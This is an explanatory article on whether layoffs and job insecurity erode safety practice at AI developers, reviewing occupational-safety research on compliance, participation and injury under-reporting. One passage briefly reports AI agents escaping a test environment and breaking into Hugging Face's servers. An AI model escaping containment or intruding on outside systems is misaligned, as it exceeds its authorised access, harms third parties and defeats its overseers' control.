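# Do layoffs and job insecurity erode safety practice inside AI developers?

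## What layoffs, job insecurity and safety practice mean

Researchers in occupational safety have studied for decades how staff cuts and the fear of losing a job affect safe working. Most of what they know comes from factories, mines, hospitals and aviation. The question now applies to AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, because some of the people who test those models for dangerous abilities work at firms that are cutting staff. Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, in July 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) linked such cuts to the cost of AI, on which the largest technology companies expected to spend over $700 billion that year while under pressure to show a return. Meta had laid off a tenth of its employees in May, as Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). It is hard to say whether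 such cuts make AI models less safe, because the direct evidence is mostly news reports and statements by companies and their former employees. Much of the argument therefore has to rely on evidence from other industries.

### Layoffs, restructuring, insecurity and retaliation

A *layoff* ends people's jobs for reasons other than their own conduct, such as a shortage of money or a dropped product. It is one form of *downsizing*, which covers any deliberate cut in the number of employees. A company can also downsize by leaving posts unfilled or by paying employees who volunteer to leave, as Microsoft did earlier in 2026 when it offered buyouts to about 7% of its US workforce. According to Fortune (2026), an employer that lays people off has to assess each person's skills and performance to limit the risk of lawsuits, while a buyout leaves the choice to the employee. Buyouts are therefore gentler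 on staff, but they give the employer less control over which skills it loses.

*Restructuring* changes teams, reporting lines or duties, and it may not eliminate any jobs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks, among senior staff in other teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

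*Job insecurity* is a perception. Shoss's 2017 review, *Job Insecurity*, defines it as "a threat to the continuity and stability of employment" and separates it from the threat's causes and consequences. In-Mind's *Job insecurity climate* describes two forms: quantitative insecurity, which is worry about losing the job, and qualitative insecurity, which is worry about losing valued parts of it, such as working conditions, pay growth or the prospect of promotion. A safety researcher who is sure of her salary but expects to lose her team has only the qualitative kind. Downsizing can unsettle even employees whose own jobs are not under threat. OSHwiki's *Job insecurity* points out that people who have already received notice are no longer insecure in this sense, because they know what is coming and can prepare for it.

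A rumour is enough to make employees worry about losing their jobs. In January 2026, posts on Reddit and on Blind, a site where tech workers write anonymously, apparently led to reports that Microsoft would cut between 11,000 and 22,000 jobs that month. Microsoft flatly denied this, according to Halverson's *Microsoft layoff rumors ‘100 percent made up,’ exec says*. Employees still had some reason to be nervous, because Microsoft had laid off 15,000 people in several waves in 2025, and industry rumours that year had soon proved right.

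*Retaliation* is punishment of a worker, up to dismissal, for reporting a problem or raising a concern. The threat of retaliation differs from ordinary job insecurity in a way that matters for safety, because workers can avoid retaliation by keeping quiet. Silence doesn't remove the risk of a layoff, though a worker may hope that a reputation for being easy to work with will help. A single dismissal could frighten staff even at a company that is hiring heavily. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 was not a layoff, and the two sides dispute whether it was retaliation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the three had broken rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they feared that open disagreement would be discouraged.

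These distinctions limit what any one study can prove. A survey of miners who expect their pit to close provides evidence about job insecurity, but little about an engineer with a secure job who wonders what will happen if she sends a memo raising a safety concern.

### Safety practice and accidents

Safety practice is how people behave, as distinct from the accidents that sometimes result. Researchers used to call both "safety performance". *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), which pooled the results of 90 earlier studies, set out to separate them. It divided safe behaviour into two kinds. *Safety compliance* is behaviour that the organisation requires, such as wearing protective equipment or following a procedure. *Safety participation* is voluntary and supports the safety of the whole organisation more than the worker's own: helping colleagues, speaking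 up, whistle-blowing, or pushing for a change in how things are done.

*Safety reporting* means telling the organisation or a regulator about injuries, errors, near misses or hazards. It can be compliance, such as filling in an incident form that the rules require, or participation, such as telling a manager that the form leaves out the real problem. Reporting needs separate treatment because most official accident figures depend on someone deciding to report an accident.

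*Determinants of safety outcomes and performance* (Cornelissen, Van Hoof and De Jong, 2017), a review of research in four high-risk industries, defines an *incident* as an event that could have done harm, such as an error or a near miss. An incident that damages property or costs money is an *accident*, and an accident that hurts someone is an *injury*. Most workers are not injured in most years, so injury counts are a poor measure of safety in a small workforce. Christian and colleagues argue that researchers can predict behaviour more accurately than injuries because it happens every day.

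### What safety work consists of at an AI developer

The central activity is *evaluation*, in which staff test a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, often before release. At OpenAI this work covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Before a release, somebody has to compare the results with the company's limits and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. After release, staff watch the model for misuse and for behaviour that the tests missed.

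Safety practice also includes investigating what went wrong after an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and OpenAI's own researchers had to talk to METR as part of their jobs. Finally, safety practice includes raising concerns with a manager, one of the company's oversight groups, a regulator or the press.

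The older categories fit this work fairly well. An engineer who runs every test on the release checklist is complying. If the model passes a test but behaves oddly, and she spends two days finding out why though no rule requires it, she is participating. When she writes it up for the people who decide on the release, she is reporting. Participation probably matters more here than in a mature industry, because a checklist can't cover dangers that nobody has encountered yet.

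A miner who ignores a safety rule puts himself at risk, whereas an AI evaluator who skips a test mostly endangers strangers. Cornelissen and colleagues left hospitals out of their review because safety research there is mainly about protecting other people, and left out aviation because its workers need so much education and training. Both reasons also apply to AI developers, so the large literature on blue-collar work is a less natural comparison for them than research on hospitals or aviation.

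### From a cut to a harm

The worry about layoffs is that they start a chain of events that ends in harm. After a company cuts staff, the employees who stay, whom researchers call *survivors*, may feel threatened. Or the organisation may lose capacity, because the people who knew how to do something have left and the others have no spare hours. In either case, people skip steps, stop volunteering, or keep doubts to themselves. Eventually someone skips a step that mattered, and somebody is harmed.

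Christian and colleagues describe the later part of this chain in general terms. Working conditions affect what workers know about safety and how motivated they are to act on it. Knowledge and motivation shape behaviour, which in turn affects accidents. Fear of a layoff would mainly affect motivation, while the departure of experienced people directly reduces knowledge. Li (2022), in *Influencing mechanism of coal miners’ safety compliance*, proposed that job insecurity also affects attention. Worry about the job exhausts miners emotionally, their minds wander, and they fail to follow the rules. If Li is right, job insecurity can make a workforce less safe even when nobody decides to break a rule.

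Layoffs could weaken safety practice at an AI developer through fear or through lost expertise. If the company lays off a tenth of its staff a month before a release, an evaluator who gets an ambiguous result might worry about who will be blamed for a delay and record the result as noise. Or nobody may be afraid, but the colleague who built the test for knowledge of biological weapons has taken a buyout, and no one left can tell that the test has stopped working. Stronger protection for people who speak up would help the frightened evaluator but would not fix the broken test.

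Any link may also fail. A worried employee may follow the rules more strictly than before, to avoid giving anyone a reason to lay her off. The cuts may fall entirely on the sales department. A skipped check may have no consequences for years, or ever.

### How researchers test the chain, and what gets in the way

Much of the evidence is reported as a *correlation coefficient*, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two things go together. At +1 they rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. By a common rule of thumb, which Christian and colleagues follow, a coefficient between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak, one between 0.3 and 0.5 is moderate, and one of 0.5 or more is strong, ignoring the sign. Li surveyed 447 Chinese coal miners and found a correlation of −0.47 between job insecurity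 and safety compliance. Miners who worried more about their jobs tended to say that they followed the rules less. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, here about 22%, so most of the variation in compliance went with other things.

Li asked the miners all the questions at one time, in May 2021, so the correlation doesn't establish what causes what, and the order of events in the proposed chain comes from theory. Worry about losing their jobs may have made the miners careless, or careless miners may have worried because repeated violations put them at risk of dismissal. A badly run mine could also have caused both the worry and the carelessness. The same problem arises with whole companies. A failing firm cuts staff, but it also tends to skimp on training and maintenance, so the lack of money may cause the accidents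 that follow a layoff.

Chinese coal mining shows how a raw trend can mislead. According to Li, the number of working mines fell from about 10,800 in 2015 to about 5,300 in 2020, and the number of miners fell by more than 30%. Safety improved over the same period, and by 2020 the industry's death rate had dropped to 0.054 per million tonnes of coal. This doesn't show that layoffs made mining safer, because the government was closing outdated mines, which were probably among the more dangerous ones, and restructuring the rest of the industry at the same time.

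A *longitudinal study* partly addresses this problem by following the same people or workplaces over time. Suppose workers who felt insecure in January follow the rules less in July than their own January behaviour would predict. Carelessness in July can't have caused insecurity in January, so the reverse explanation is much weaker. A common cause, such as a plant that was in decline all along, could still explain both.

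In a *natural experiment*, an outside event determines who faces the threat of layoffs, much as a researcher might by drawing lots. Researchers then compare the people affected with similar people who were not. For example, a head office might close one of two similar plants for tax reasons. This comparison can come close to showing cause if the event had nothing to do with safety. The Chinese closures don't meet that condition if officials picked the mines partly because they were old and dangerous.

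A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Christian and colleagues combined 31 results, covering 15,327 people, on the relationship between safe behaviour and workers' views of their employer's commitment to safety. The average correlation was 0.39, or 0.49 after correcting for the imprecision of the questionnaires. The same views had a correlation of only −0.14 with accidents and injuries. A chain of causes would produce this kind of drop. If nothing else connects the first cause to the final outcome, their correlation is the product of the correlations at each step, so three steps of 0.4 each give only 0.06. A real effect of layoffs on accidents could therefore be too small for most single studies to detect.

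Pooling studies evens out chance errors, but it can't remove a fault that the studies share. In the comparisons where Christian and colleagues checked the source of the data, 92% of the measures of individual workers' safety came from the workers themselves. Self-report can distort the results in either direction. A gloomy respondent may rate both his prospects and his own conduct poorly, which creates a correlation that comes from his mood. But in Li's survey, the mining group's personnel department helped to hand out the forms, so a miner afraid for his job had reason to overstate how safely he worked, even if the forms were anonymous. That would make the true relation stronger than the measured one. Workers' own accounts also don't always produce larger correlations. When Christian and colleagues compared the shared views of whole work groups with accidents, the correlation was −0.42 for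 accidents in medical and official records and −0.21 for those that workers reported in surveys. A systematic review like that of Cornelissen and colleagues has a further limit, since it counts how many findings point each way without estimating the size of an effect.

Official records can understate incidents after layoffs because insecure workers may stop reporting them. At a hypothetical plant, workers report 60 of the 100 incidents that occur each year. After a layoff, incidents rise to 120 a year, but workers report only 40% of them, or 48. The official records then show a 20% drop, although the actual number of incidents rose by 20%.

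## Job insecurity and following safety rules

Workers who fear a layoff rarely know how managers will choose whom to let go. Tahira Probst, a psychologist at Washington State University Vancouver who has run many of the studies on job insecurity and safety, argues that they guess from what managers seem to reward. This is usually output, since a supervisor can count the chickens a worker cuts up in a shift but not the injuries avoided by working carefully. Following safety rules also takes time, so a worker who stops a machine before clearing a jam produces less that hour than one who reaches in. In *Safety and Insecurity* (2004), Probst predicted that insecure workers would concentrate on production and neglect safety unless the company clearly signaled that safety counted too.

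On this account, safety knowledge and motivation fall before compliance does. A worker who thinks that safe conduct won't save her job has less reason to learn the procedures and less motivation to apply the ones she knows, so she follows them less. Probst and colleagues in Rome later proposed that insecure workers also make excuses for breaking rules, which psychologists call moral disengagement. For example, a worker may decide that she doesn't owe obedience to an employer who is about to betray her.

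The rival prediction is that insecure workers follow the rules more closely, because a recorded violation gives managers an easy reason to lay them off. In both predictions, workers are trying to look worth keeping, and the only difference is what they think managers look at. Li's explanation, that worry exhausts miners until their minds wander, doesn't depend on what managers look at.

### The poultry plants and the glass factory

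In 2001, Probst and her colleague Ty Brubaker published the first study specifically on this question. They surveyed 237 workers at two American poultry-processing plants in the spring and fall of 1999, according to ABC News' *Downsizing Linked to Worker Injury* (2001). The work involved sharp tools and boiling water. At one plant, the company had laid off an entire shift, and there were rumours that the whole plant would close. At the other, it was replacing the swing shift with a night shift, and people who couldn't work nights, such as single parents without childcare, expected to lose their jobs. The first survey came immediately after the company announced the changes and the second six months later, EHS Today reported in *Downsizing Can Lead to Increased Worker Illness, Injury* (2001).

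Workers who were more worried about their jobs knew less about safety policy, felt less motivated to follow it and said they followed it less. Lower compliance was associated with more accidents and injuries, mostly to wrists, hands and arms. The motivation was extrinsic, meaning it depended on expecting a reward or a punishment. This fits Probst's account well, because extrinsic motivation should weaken if workers conclude that managers don't reward safety.

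The second survey also let Probst and Brubaker account for each worker's earlier behaviour, which weakens the reverse explanation. The effect of fear is harder to separate from that of workload. Managers at both plants expected the same output from fewer people, according to *Downsizing and layoffs affect health, safety of those who stay* (2007), and a worker covering for a missing colleague may cut corners even if she isn't worried about her own job. Workload alone doesn't easily explain why more worried workers complied less than calmer colleagues at the same plant, though it might if the shifts under threat were also the most short-handed. There was no plant without job cuts for comparison, and the workers reported their own behaviour.

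Evidence for the rival prediction appeared in the same journal in the same year. In *Designing a Safer Workplace*, Parker, Axtell and Turner (2001) followed 161 shop-floor workers at a manufacturer, which Probst describes as a glass factory, over 18 months. They asked about compliance in a fairly strict sense, meaning wearing protective equipment, following procedures and reporting incidents through the proper channels. They expected workers with secure jobs to behave more safely but, according to Probst, found the opposite. This result deserves some weight because the study followed workers over time and the finding contradicted the researchers' expectation.

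Other surveys hint at the same pattern, though none was about safety rules in particular. Probst, Stewart and colleagues (2007), in *Productivity, counterproductive and creativity*, surveyed 144 employees and found that the insecure ones reported fewer counterproductive behaviours, a category that includes theft, lateness and neglect of equipment. Surveys of more than 600 American employees, described in *Job Insecurity Harms Both Employees and Employers* (2022), suggest that insecure workers may try to perform better and stick more closely to what the company asks of them, but the article concludes that stoking fear of job loss is often counterproductive.

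### Threatening people with layoffs in a laboratory

An experiment can show whether job insecurity leads people to break safety rules or the reverse, because the experimenter decides who faces a layoff. Probst ran one and reported in *Layoffs and tradeoffs* (2002) that participants threatened with layoffs broke more safety rules and produced lower-quality work than participants whose positions were secure. They put production ahead of safety, as her theory predicted.

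The 2007 research by Probst and colleagues included a similar experiment with 104 undergraduates, whose average age of about 30 was higher than usual. Those who faced layoffs produced more but were less creative. Washington State Magazine's *Closing minds* (2009) calls this a loss of "cognitive flexibility". This matters for work that rules don't fully cover, such as working out why an AI model passed a test but behaved oddly. However, the finding is about creativity, and nobody in the experiment was doing safety work.

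Simulations like these show that the threat of a layoff can make people trade safety or quality for output, but they are a poor guide to how much people do so at work. A participant who fails loses only a pretend job, so the experiment probably produces less fear than a real threat would. But a participant who breaks a safety rule doesn't risk injury, so there is less to deter them than there would be on a factory floor. These distortions push in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The experimenter also sets the rewards. If the task makes output easy to see and safety easy to neglect, the participants' behaviour is weak evidence of how people act in firms that dismiss them for violations.

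Evidence from real workplaces is mixed on whether fear raises output. Andrews (2016) reports that growth in American labour productivity sped up from 2.1% shortly before the 2007–09 recession to 3.16% during it, which fits the idea that frightened people work harder. But national figures can't separate extra effort from other changes, such as firms laying off their less productive workers. Strunk, Goldhaber and colleagues (2018), in *Are There Hidden Costs Associated With Conducting Layoffs?*, found that teachers in Los Angeles and Washington State became less productive when the layoff process affected them. *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (2017) describes a field experiment at a call centre in which researchers laid off part of the workforce between two shifts, and the output of those who stayed fell by 12%. The job lasted only two shifts,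 so the remaining workers had no career there to protect and were probably reacting to how the managers had treated their colleagues.

If job insecurity leaves workers demoralised rather than frantic, they may do less of everything, including safety work. A company can then become less safe without producing more.

### What the studies show when pooled

*A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* (Sverke, Låstad and colleagues, 2019) combined 31 samples, covering 18,680 people, on job insecurity and safe behaviour. The average correlation was −0.16, or −0.18 after correcting for imprecise questionnaires. That is weak by the usual rule of thumb, but it is unlikely to be due to sampling error, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to −0.10. The measure of safe behaviour combines several things, including rule-following and (scored in reverse) risk-taking, so it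 is close to safety compliance but not identical.

The correlation varies widely around this average. Sverke and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.43 and +0.06 in about 80% of settings. If the settings follow a bell curve, the more insecure workers would be the safer ones in roughly one in six settings, so the glass factory is less unusual than it first appears. Li's correlation of −0.47 among Chinese coal miners is stronger than any in this range, so those miners should not be treated as typical.

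Nearly all of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers asked about insecurity and safety at the same time. Sverke and colleagues found too few longitudinal studies of safety to compare the two designs. They could make the comparison for other kinds of work behaviour:

| Behaviour | Correlation with job insecurity, measured at the same time | Correlation with job insecurity, measured earlier |
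|---|---|---|
| Doing the core tasks of the job | −0.16 (43 samples) | −0.04 (10 samples) |
| Helping colleagues and other voluntary effort | −0.15 (35 samples) | −0.08 (2 samples) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.10 (16 samples) | 0.16 (3 samples) |

The correlation between job insecurity and performance of core tasks almost disappears when the two are measured at different times. Insecurity may affect people only briefly, or a bad mood on the day of a survey may affect all their answers. The correlation with counterproductive behaviour shows no such drop, but that result is based on only three longitudinal samples. Safety compliance could follow either pattern. The longitudinal figures are also limited as evidence of cause, because Sverke and colleagues correlated insecurity at the first survey with behaviour at a later one without adjusting for initial behaviour. Probst and Brubaker's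 design allowed that adjustment.

The table counts against one piece of evidence for the rival prediction. Probst and colleagues' 144 employees reported less counterproductive behaviour when they felt insecure, but across all the samples insecure workers reported more. However, *The relationship between job insecurity and employee performance* (Medina, Bohle and colleagues, 2023), a review of 81 studies, describes the results of research in this area as "mixed and inconclusive".

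The correlation between job insecurity and safe behaviour was −0.20 in countries where at least half of employees belong to a union and −0.10 where fewer than a quarter do. Sverke and colleagues had expected strong unions to soften the effect of insecurity. They tentatively suggest that people who are used to secure jobs react more strongly when that security disappears. If so, well-paid engineers who have never had trouble finding work might react badly to a first round of layoffs. The evidence is weak, though, because the high-union group contains only three samples, apparently the same three that make up the Scandinavian group in a separate comparison of welfare systems.

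Occupation may matter more for AI developers than country does. An earlier meta-analysis, *No Security* by Sverke, Hellgren and Näswall (2002), found that job insecurity had worse effects on manual workers' behaviour than on non-manual workers' behaviour. The finding covers behaviour at work in general, not safety compliance. Still, most of the safety studies cover manual workers, so their average probably overstates the effect on desk workers.

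### Stress, exhaustion and sleep

Research on other sources of stress helps to choose between the two predictions. Psychologists distinguish *hindrance stressors*, which people experience as obstacles, from *challenge stressors*, which are demanding but offer something to gain. *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (Clarke, 2012) pooled studies of both. Hindrance stressors were associated with lower safety compliance and participation, and safe behaviour statistically accounted for their entire link with injuries. Challenge stressors had almost no relation to compliance, although Clarke had expected them to improve it.

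Most researchers class job insecurity as a hindrance. Some workers may see a threatened layoff as a challenge, a contest they can win by being careful. Even then, Clarke's results give little reason to expect better compliance.

In *Job Insecurity and Safety Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 568 employees at a Chinese state-owned oil company. Job insecurity had a correlation of −0.18 with safety compliance, close to the pooled average, and a somewhat stronger one of −0.26 with safety participation, which is voluntary. They argue that supervisors can compel even drained employees to follow rules, whereas voluntary work takes energy that worried employees no longer have. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that studies of compliance may miss a larger loss in participation. But the employees rated their own compliance at 6.45 out of 7 on average. Scores that high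 leave little variation for insecurity to explain, which alone could make the correlation with compliance look smaller.

Insecure employees at the oil company also slept worse and felt less engaged in their work. Once Zhang and colleagues controlled for sleep and engagement, the remaining link between insecurity and compliance was close to zero. Li's survey of miners suggests that emotional exhaustion plays a similar role. Insecurity correlated with exhaustion at 0.45, and exhaustion correlated with compliance at −0.56, which is stronger than the direct correlation between insecurity and compliance. Workers answered each survey only once, though, so a miner may instead feel insecure because he is worn out and knows that his work is suffering.

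Li's miners also gave very different answers about their own conduct. Their average compliance score was 2.33 out of 5, so they tended to disagree with statements such as one about using all the necessary safety equipment. Either they were unusually frank or there was a problem with the scale. Li also cites a study of 158 South African gold miners in which job insecurity and work stress were both associated with lower compliance. The researchers surveyed whichever miners were easiest to reach, so this evidence from a second country adds little certainty.

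If exhaustion and lost sleep cause much of the harm to safety practice, rewarding safe behaviour will not fully reverse it. Rewards can motivate an evaluator to read every test result carefully, but a tired evaluator may still miss one.

### Whether a strong safety climate protects compliance

*Safety climate* is workers' shared view of how much management values safety against output. Probst thought differences in safety climate could explain why the poultry plants and the glass factory gave opposite results. The poultry company wanted the same output from fewer people, and safety played no clear part in deciding who would lose their jobs. The glass manufacturer was running safety campaigns and new training, so its workers had reason to think a good safety record would help them keep theirs. Probst proposed this explanation after the results were in, and any two companies differ in many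 other ways, so it needed a separate test.

Probst surveyed 136 production workers at one manufacturer in the Pacific Northwest to test whether job insecurity went with less safety compliance mainly among workers who thought the safety climate was weak. On the whole, the workers thought their employer put production first. They rated the importance to the company of meeting production schedules at 4.33 out of 5, and that of following safety rules at 3.57. Their opinions of the safety climate varied, including between work groups, which made the test possible.

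It did. Taken by itself, job insecurity had a correlation of −0.24 with compliance. Probst then fitted an equation in which the effect of insecurity could change with the climate. Assuming that she measured both from their averages, as the method she followed recommends, the slope for compliance is

$$\text{slope} = -0.07 + 0.17 \times C,$$

where $C$ is the number of points by which a worker rated the climate above the average, on a seven-point scale. For a worker who rated it one point below average, the slope is −0.24, so more insecurity goes with less compliance. For one who rated it a point above average, the slope is +0.10. The positive figure is small, and Probst claims only that a strong climate reduces or removes the harm. But the calculation shows how one theory can accommodate both the poultry plants and the glass factory.

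The same pattern appeared for safety knowledge, near misses and injuries. This is encouraging for employers, because a company that has to cut jobs may still be able to maintain compliance with safety rules. In *Job insecurity can have an impact on worker safety*, Probst suggests ways to show employees that safety matters, such as an employee-of-the-month award for safety and supervisors who praise careful work as well as criticising violations.

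The theory needs a stronger test. All 136 people worked for the same company, so Probst compared workers' opinions of one employer, not employers with strong and weak safety climates. Insecure workers also tended to rate the climate lower, with a correlation of −0.46. Layoffs may themselves persuade workers that management doesn't care about safety, which would weaken the protection from a strong climate just when the company needed it. A study of many companies before and after some of them cut jobs would be much more convincing. Probst recommended studying several organisations and following workers over time.

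### How much a correlation of −0.16 matters

With a correlation of −0.16, job insecurity accounts for less than 3% of the variation in safe behaviour. If a workforce were split into a more insecure half and a more secure half, and scores followed a bell curve, about 45% of the insecure half would be safer than the typical worker, compared with about 55% of the secure half. Knowing that an engineer is worried about her job therefore gives a manager almost no information about whether she follows the rules.

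The effect on a whole organisation can be more serious, because a layoff announcement frightens many people at once. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 workers, 50 are careless enough to worry a safety inspector. An announcement then raises everyone's insecurity by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely people differ. If the correlation reflects cause and effect, average compliance falls by 0.16 of a standard deviation, which most people would not notice in their colleagues. But the number of workers careless enough to worry the inspector rises from 50 to about 69.

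This is probably an upper estimate, because some of the correlation likely comes from mood or badly run workplaces. The number would rise only to about 54 with the longitudinal figure for core tasks, −0.04, but would more than double, to about 120, with a correlation as strong as Li's. Whether the extra lapses cause accidents depends on how many other safeguards there are to catch a skipped step.

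## Job insecurity and reporting injuries, errors and hazards

A skipped step does less damage if someone reports it to a person who can act. Unlike following rules, reporting leaves a record. A worker who stops the machine before clearing a jam loses a minute, and nobody remembers it. If she reports that she cut her hand, her name goes on a form that a manager may recall when choosing whom to lay off. She may therefore obey every procedure and still not report what went wrong.

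Safety compliance and accident reporting can even move in opposite directions. Probst, Petitta and colleagues (2018), in *Moderating effects of contingent work on the relationship between job insecurity*, surveyed 1,228 employees in Italy and compared permanent staff with contingent workers, who have no lasting contract. When jobs felt insecure, the contingent workers followed safety rules less, knew less about safety and did less voluntary safety work than the permanent staff, but they reported their accidents more accurately.

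### Counting what nobody reported

Probst's laboratory at Washington State University distinguishes between workers not reporting injuries to their employer and employers not reporting them to the regulator. Official figures miss the injuries in both cases.

The simplest way to measure under-reporting is to ask employees about it. Petitta, Probst and colleagues (2020), in *Economic stress, emotional contagion and safety outcomes*, asked employees how many accidents they had reported over the past 12 months and how many they had experienced without reporting. People forget minor accidents, though, and the question's wording may affect how many they remember. Probst, Petitta and Barbaranelli, in *Comparing recall vs. recognition measures of accident under-reporting*, compared a free-recall question with one that asks people to recognise what happened to them.

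Researchers can also compare survey answers with official records, or two sets of records with each other. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* linked a survey of 214 hospital employees to the hospital's injury register and found only 36% agreement between the two injury rates. Emotional exhaustion was the strongest predictor of under-reporting, perhaps because exhausted staff don't get round to filling in the form.

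Both methods miss injuries that appear in neither source. *Capture–recapture*, a technique that biologists use to count wild animals, estimates that remainder from the overlap between two lists. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, applied it to injuries in 2013. Sweden's official register held 70,063 injuries and an insurer's files held 44,075, with 31,189 in both. The register thus contained about 71% of the injuries that the insurer knew about. If it also contained 71% of those that the insurer had missed, the true total was

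$$N = \frac{70{,}063 \times 44{,}075}{31{,}189} \approx 99{,}000.$$

The two sources together held 82,949 different injuries, so about 16% of the estimated total appeared in neither. The calculation assumes that reporting to one source doesn't affect the chance of reporting to the other. If workers who tell their employer are also more likely to tell the insurer, the sources overlap more than the calculation assumes, and the estimate of missing injuries is too low.

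### Do insecure workers report less?

The most direct evidence comes from *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting* (Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta, 2013), which surveyed 786 employees in 24 American organisations and 563 in 20 Italian ones about their accidents over one year. All worked in sectors where safety matters a great deal. In both countries, employees who felt secure in their jobs reported nearly all their accidents. Employees who felt less secure had more accidents and left more of them unreported.

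The researchers' explanation for this pattern, quoted in Barnetson (2013), is that insecure employees may have a stake in "maintaining a safe image at work". Barnetson points out that forgetfulness doesn't easily explain it, since forgetfulness should affect secure workers too. A larger number of accidents doesn't explain it either. Secure workers reported nearly all of their accidents, so if insecure workers had reported the same share, few of theirs would have gone unreported, even if they had more accidents.

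The result has not held up consistently. Petitta and Probst's team surveyed 498 Americans and 366 Italians for the 2020 study and found no significant effect of job insecurity on under-reporting in either country. Their statistical model also included financial stress, such as worry about covering monthly bills, which did predict under-reporting. The correlation between insecurity and under-reporting was only 0.08 in the United States and 0.09 in Italy even before accounting for other factors, so financial stress was probably not masking an effect of insecurity, although people who fear for their jobs also tend to worry about money.

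Samples of this size can't reliably distinguish such a weak correlation from none. The American participants also came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and many may have had jobs with few accidents to report. The earlier study is therefore the better test for hazardous work, but the later study makes a large, universal effect unlikely. The later study also suggests that some underreporting happens because people need their next pay cheque. A well-paid engineer with savings might worry about losing her job but not have that reason to hide a mistake.

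The Swedish study does not rely on workers' memories. Kreshpaj and colleagues scored how precarious each worker's employment was, based on the type and stability of the job, the number of employers and income. The share of injuries missing from both sources was 50% higher among precarious workers than among securely employed workers.

| Workers in Sweden, 2013 | Estimated share of injuries missing from both sources |
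|---|---|
| Secure employment | 15.0% |
| Borderline | 17.6% |
| Precarious employment | 22.6% |
| Employed directly | 16.2% |
| Employed through an agency | 16.8% |
| Income below 60% of the median | 21.6% |
| Income between 120% and 199% of the median | 14.2% |
| Income above 200% of the median | 21.9% |

The difference also appeared among injuries that put someone in hospital. An estimated 7.3% of these were missing for precarious workers and 2.9% for secure ones, though the first figure rests on only 115 recorded cases.

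Several results are hard to explain if fear is the main cause of under-reporting. Agency workers, whom a company can usually let go easily, under-reported about as much as direct employees. The highest earners under-reported as much as the lowest. Kreshpaj and colleagues suggest that highly paid people may be able to keep working after an injury, or may keep their salary while off sick and so have little reason to report it. Occupation mattered about as much as precariousness. The share of injuries that went unreported was 21.7% for teachers in secure employment but only 15.7% for machine operators in precarious employment. In a small Canadian study that Kreshpaj and colleagues cite, permanent workers were less likely than temporary ones to claim compensation.

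The registers also don't record how worried workers were about losing their jobs. Employment type is only a rough guide to this, because some temporary workers expect to find another job easily and some permanent ones expect a layoff. The researchers couldn't tell whether the worker or the employer had failed to report an injury. The Swedish data are therefore good evidence that unstable employment and missing reports go together, but only indirect evidence that fear of losing a job is the reason.

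### Employers and teams that discourage reports

Underreporting differed much more between companies with good and poor safety climates. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* (Park and Yoon, 2021) cites a 2008 study by Probst and two colleagues in which 81% of eligible injuries went unreported at companies with a poor safety climate, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. If two such companies each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would record 19 and the other 53, so the first would look almost three times as safe.

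These figures probably reflect gaps in the companies' record-keeping more than workers' fear of reporting injuries, and protecting workers' jobs would not fix those gaps. The study covered 37 construction companies building a semiconductor factory. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) explains that the researchers compared the injury logs that American law requires with injuries reported to the project's insurance programme. Somebody had therefore already told the insurer about the injuries missing from the logs.

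*Psychology (2014)*, an account of a conference on work and stress, describes a later survey by Probst of 1,265 workers in 27 organisations, including hotels, factories and healthcare providers. Less secure workers left more injuries unreported, but a good safety climate could overcome the effect. The similar pattern across many employers is useful because Probst's earlier evidence that climate protects safety compliance came from a single manufacturer. The survey can't show that improving the climate during layoffs would keep people reporting.

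Insecurity can also spread through a team. *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate* (Lee, Tomas and colleagues, 2023) describes how colleagues who talk about an uncertain future can come to share a view of their workplace as insecure, which researchers call a *job insecurity climate*. The University of Auckland's *Promoting Workplace Safety* summarises a 2016 study of this climate by Lixin Jiang and Probst, covering 171 employees in 40 workgroups. They measured how distressed people felt about their job security and tested whether a distressed person behaved differently in a distressed group.

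A person's own job insecurity was associated with worse safety outcomes, including compliance, injuries, attitudes to reporting and under-reporting of accidents, and the association was stronger in groups where others felt insecure too. If so, research on individual worry understates the harm after a mass layoff, when whole teams become anxious at once. One possible reason is that a worried worker may be less likely to have a colleague willing to report a problem for her if the rest of the team is worried too. However, the groups averaged only about four people, and a bad supervisor could also explain the result by making a whole group both anxious and silent.

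### Errors that harm other people

Most of these studies count injuries to the person who would report them. An AI evaluator might instead have to report her own mistake, for example if she declared a model safe and found a month later that she had set up the test wrongly. Nobody else may ever notice the mistake, and to report it she would have to admit it to people who may soon decide which evaluators to keep.

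In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson of Harvard examined drug errors, which harm patients rather than staff, in eight units at two hospitals. Units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who observed the units and interviewed staff, without knowing the error rates, tended to find more openness in units with more detected errors.

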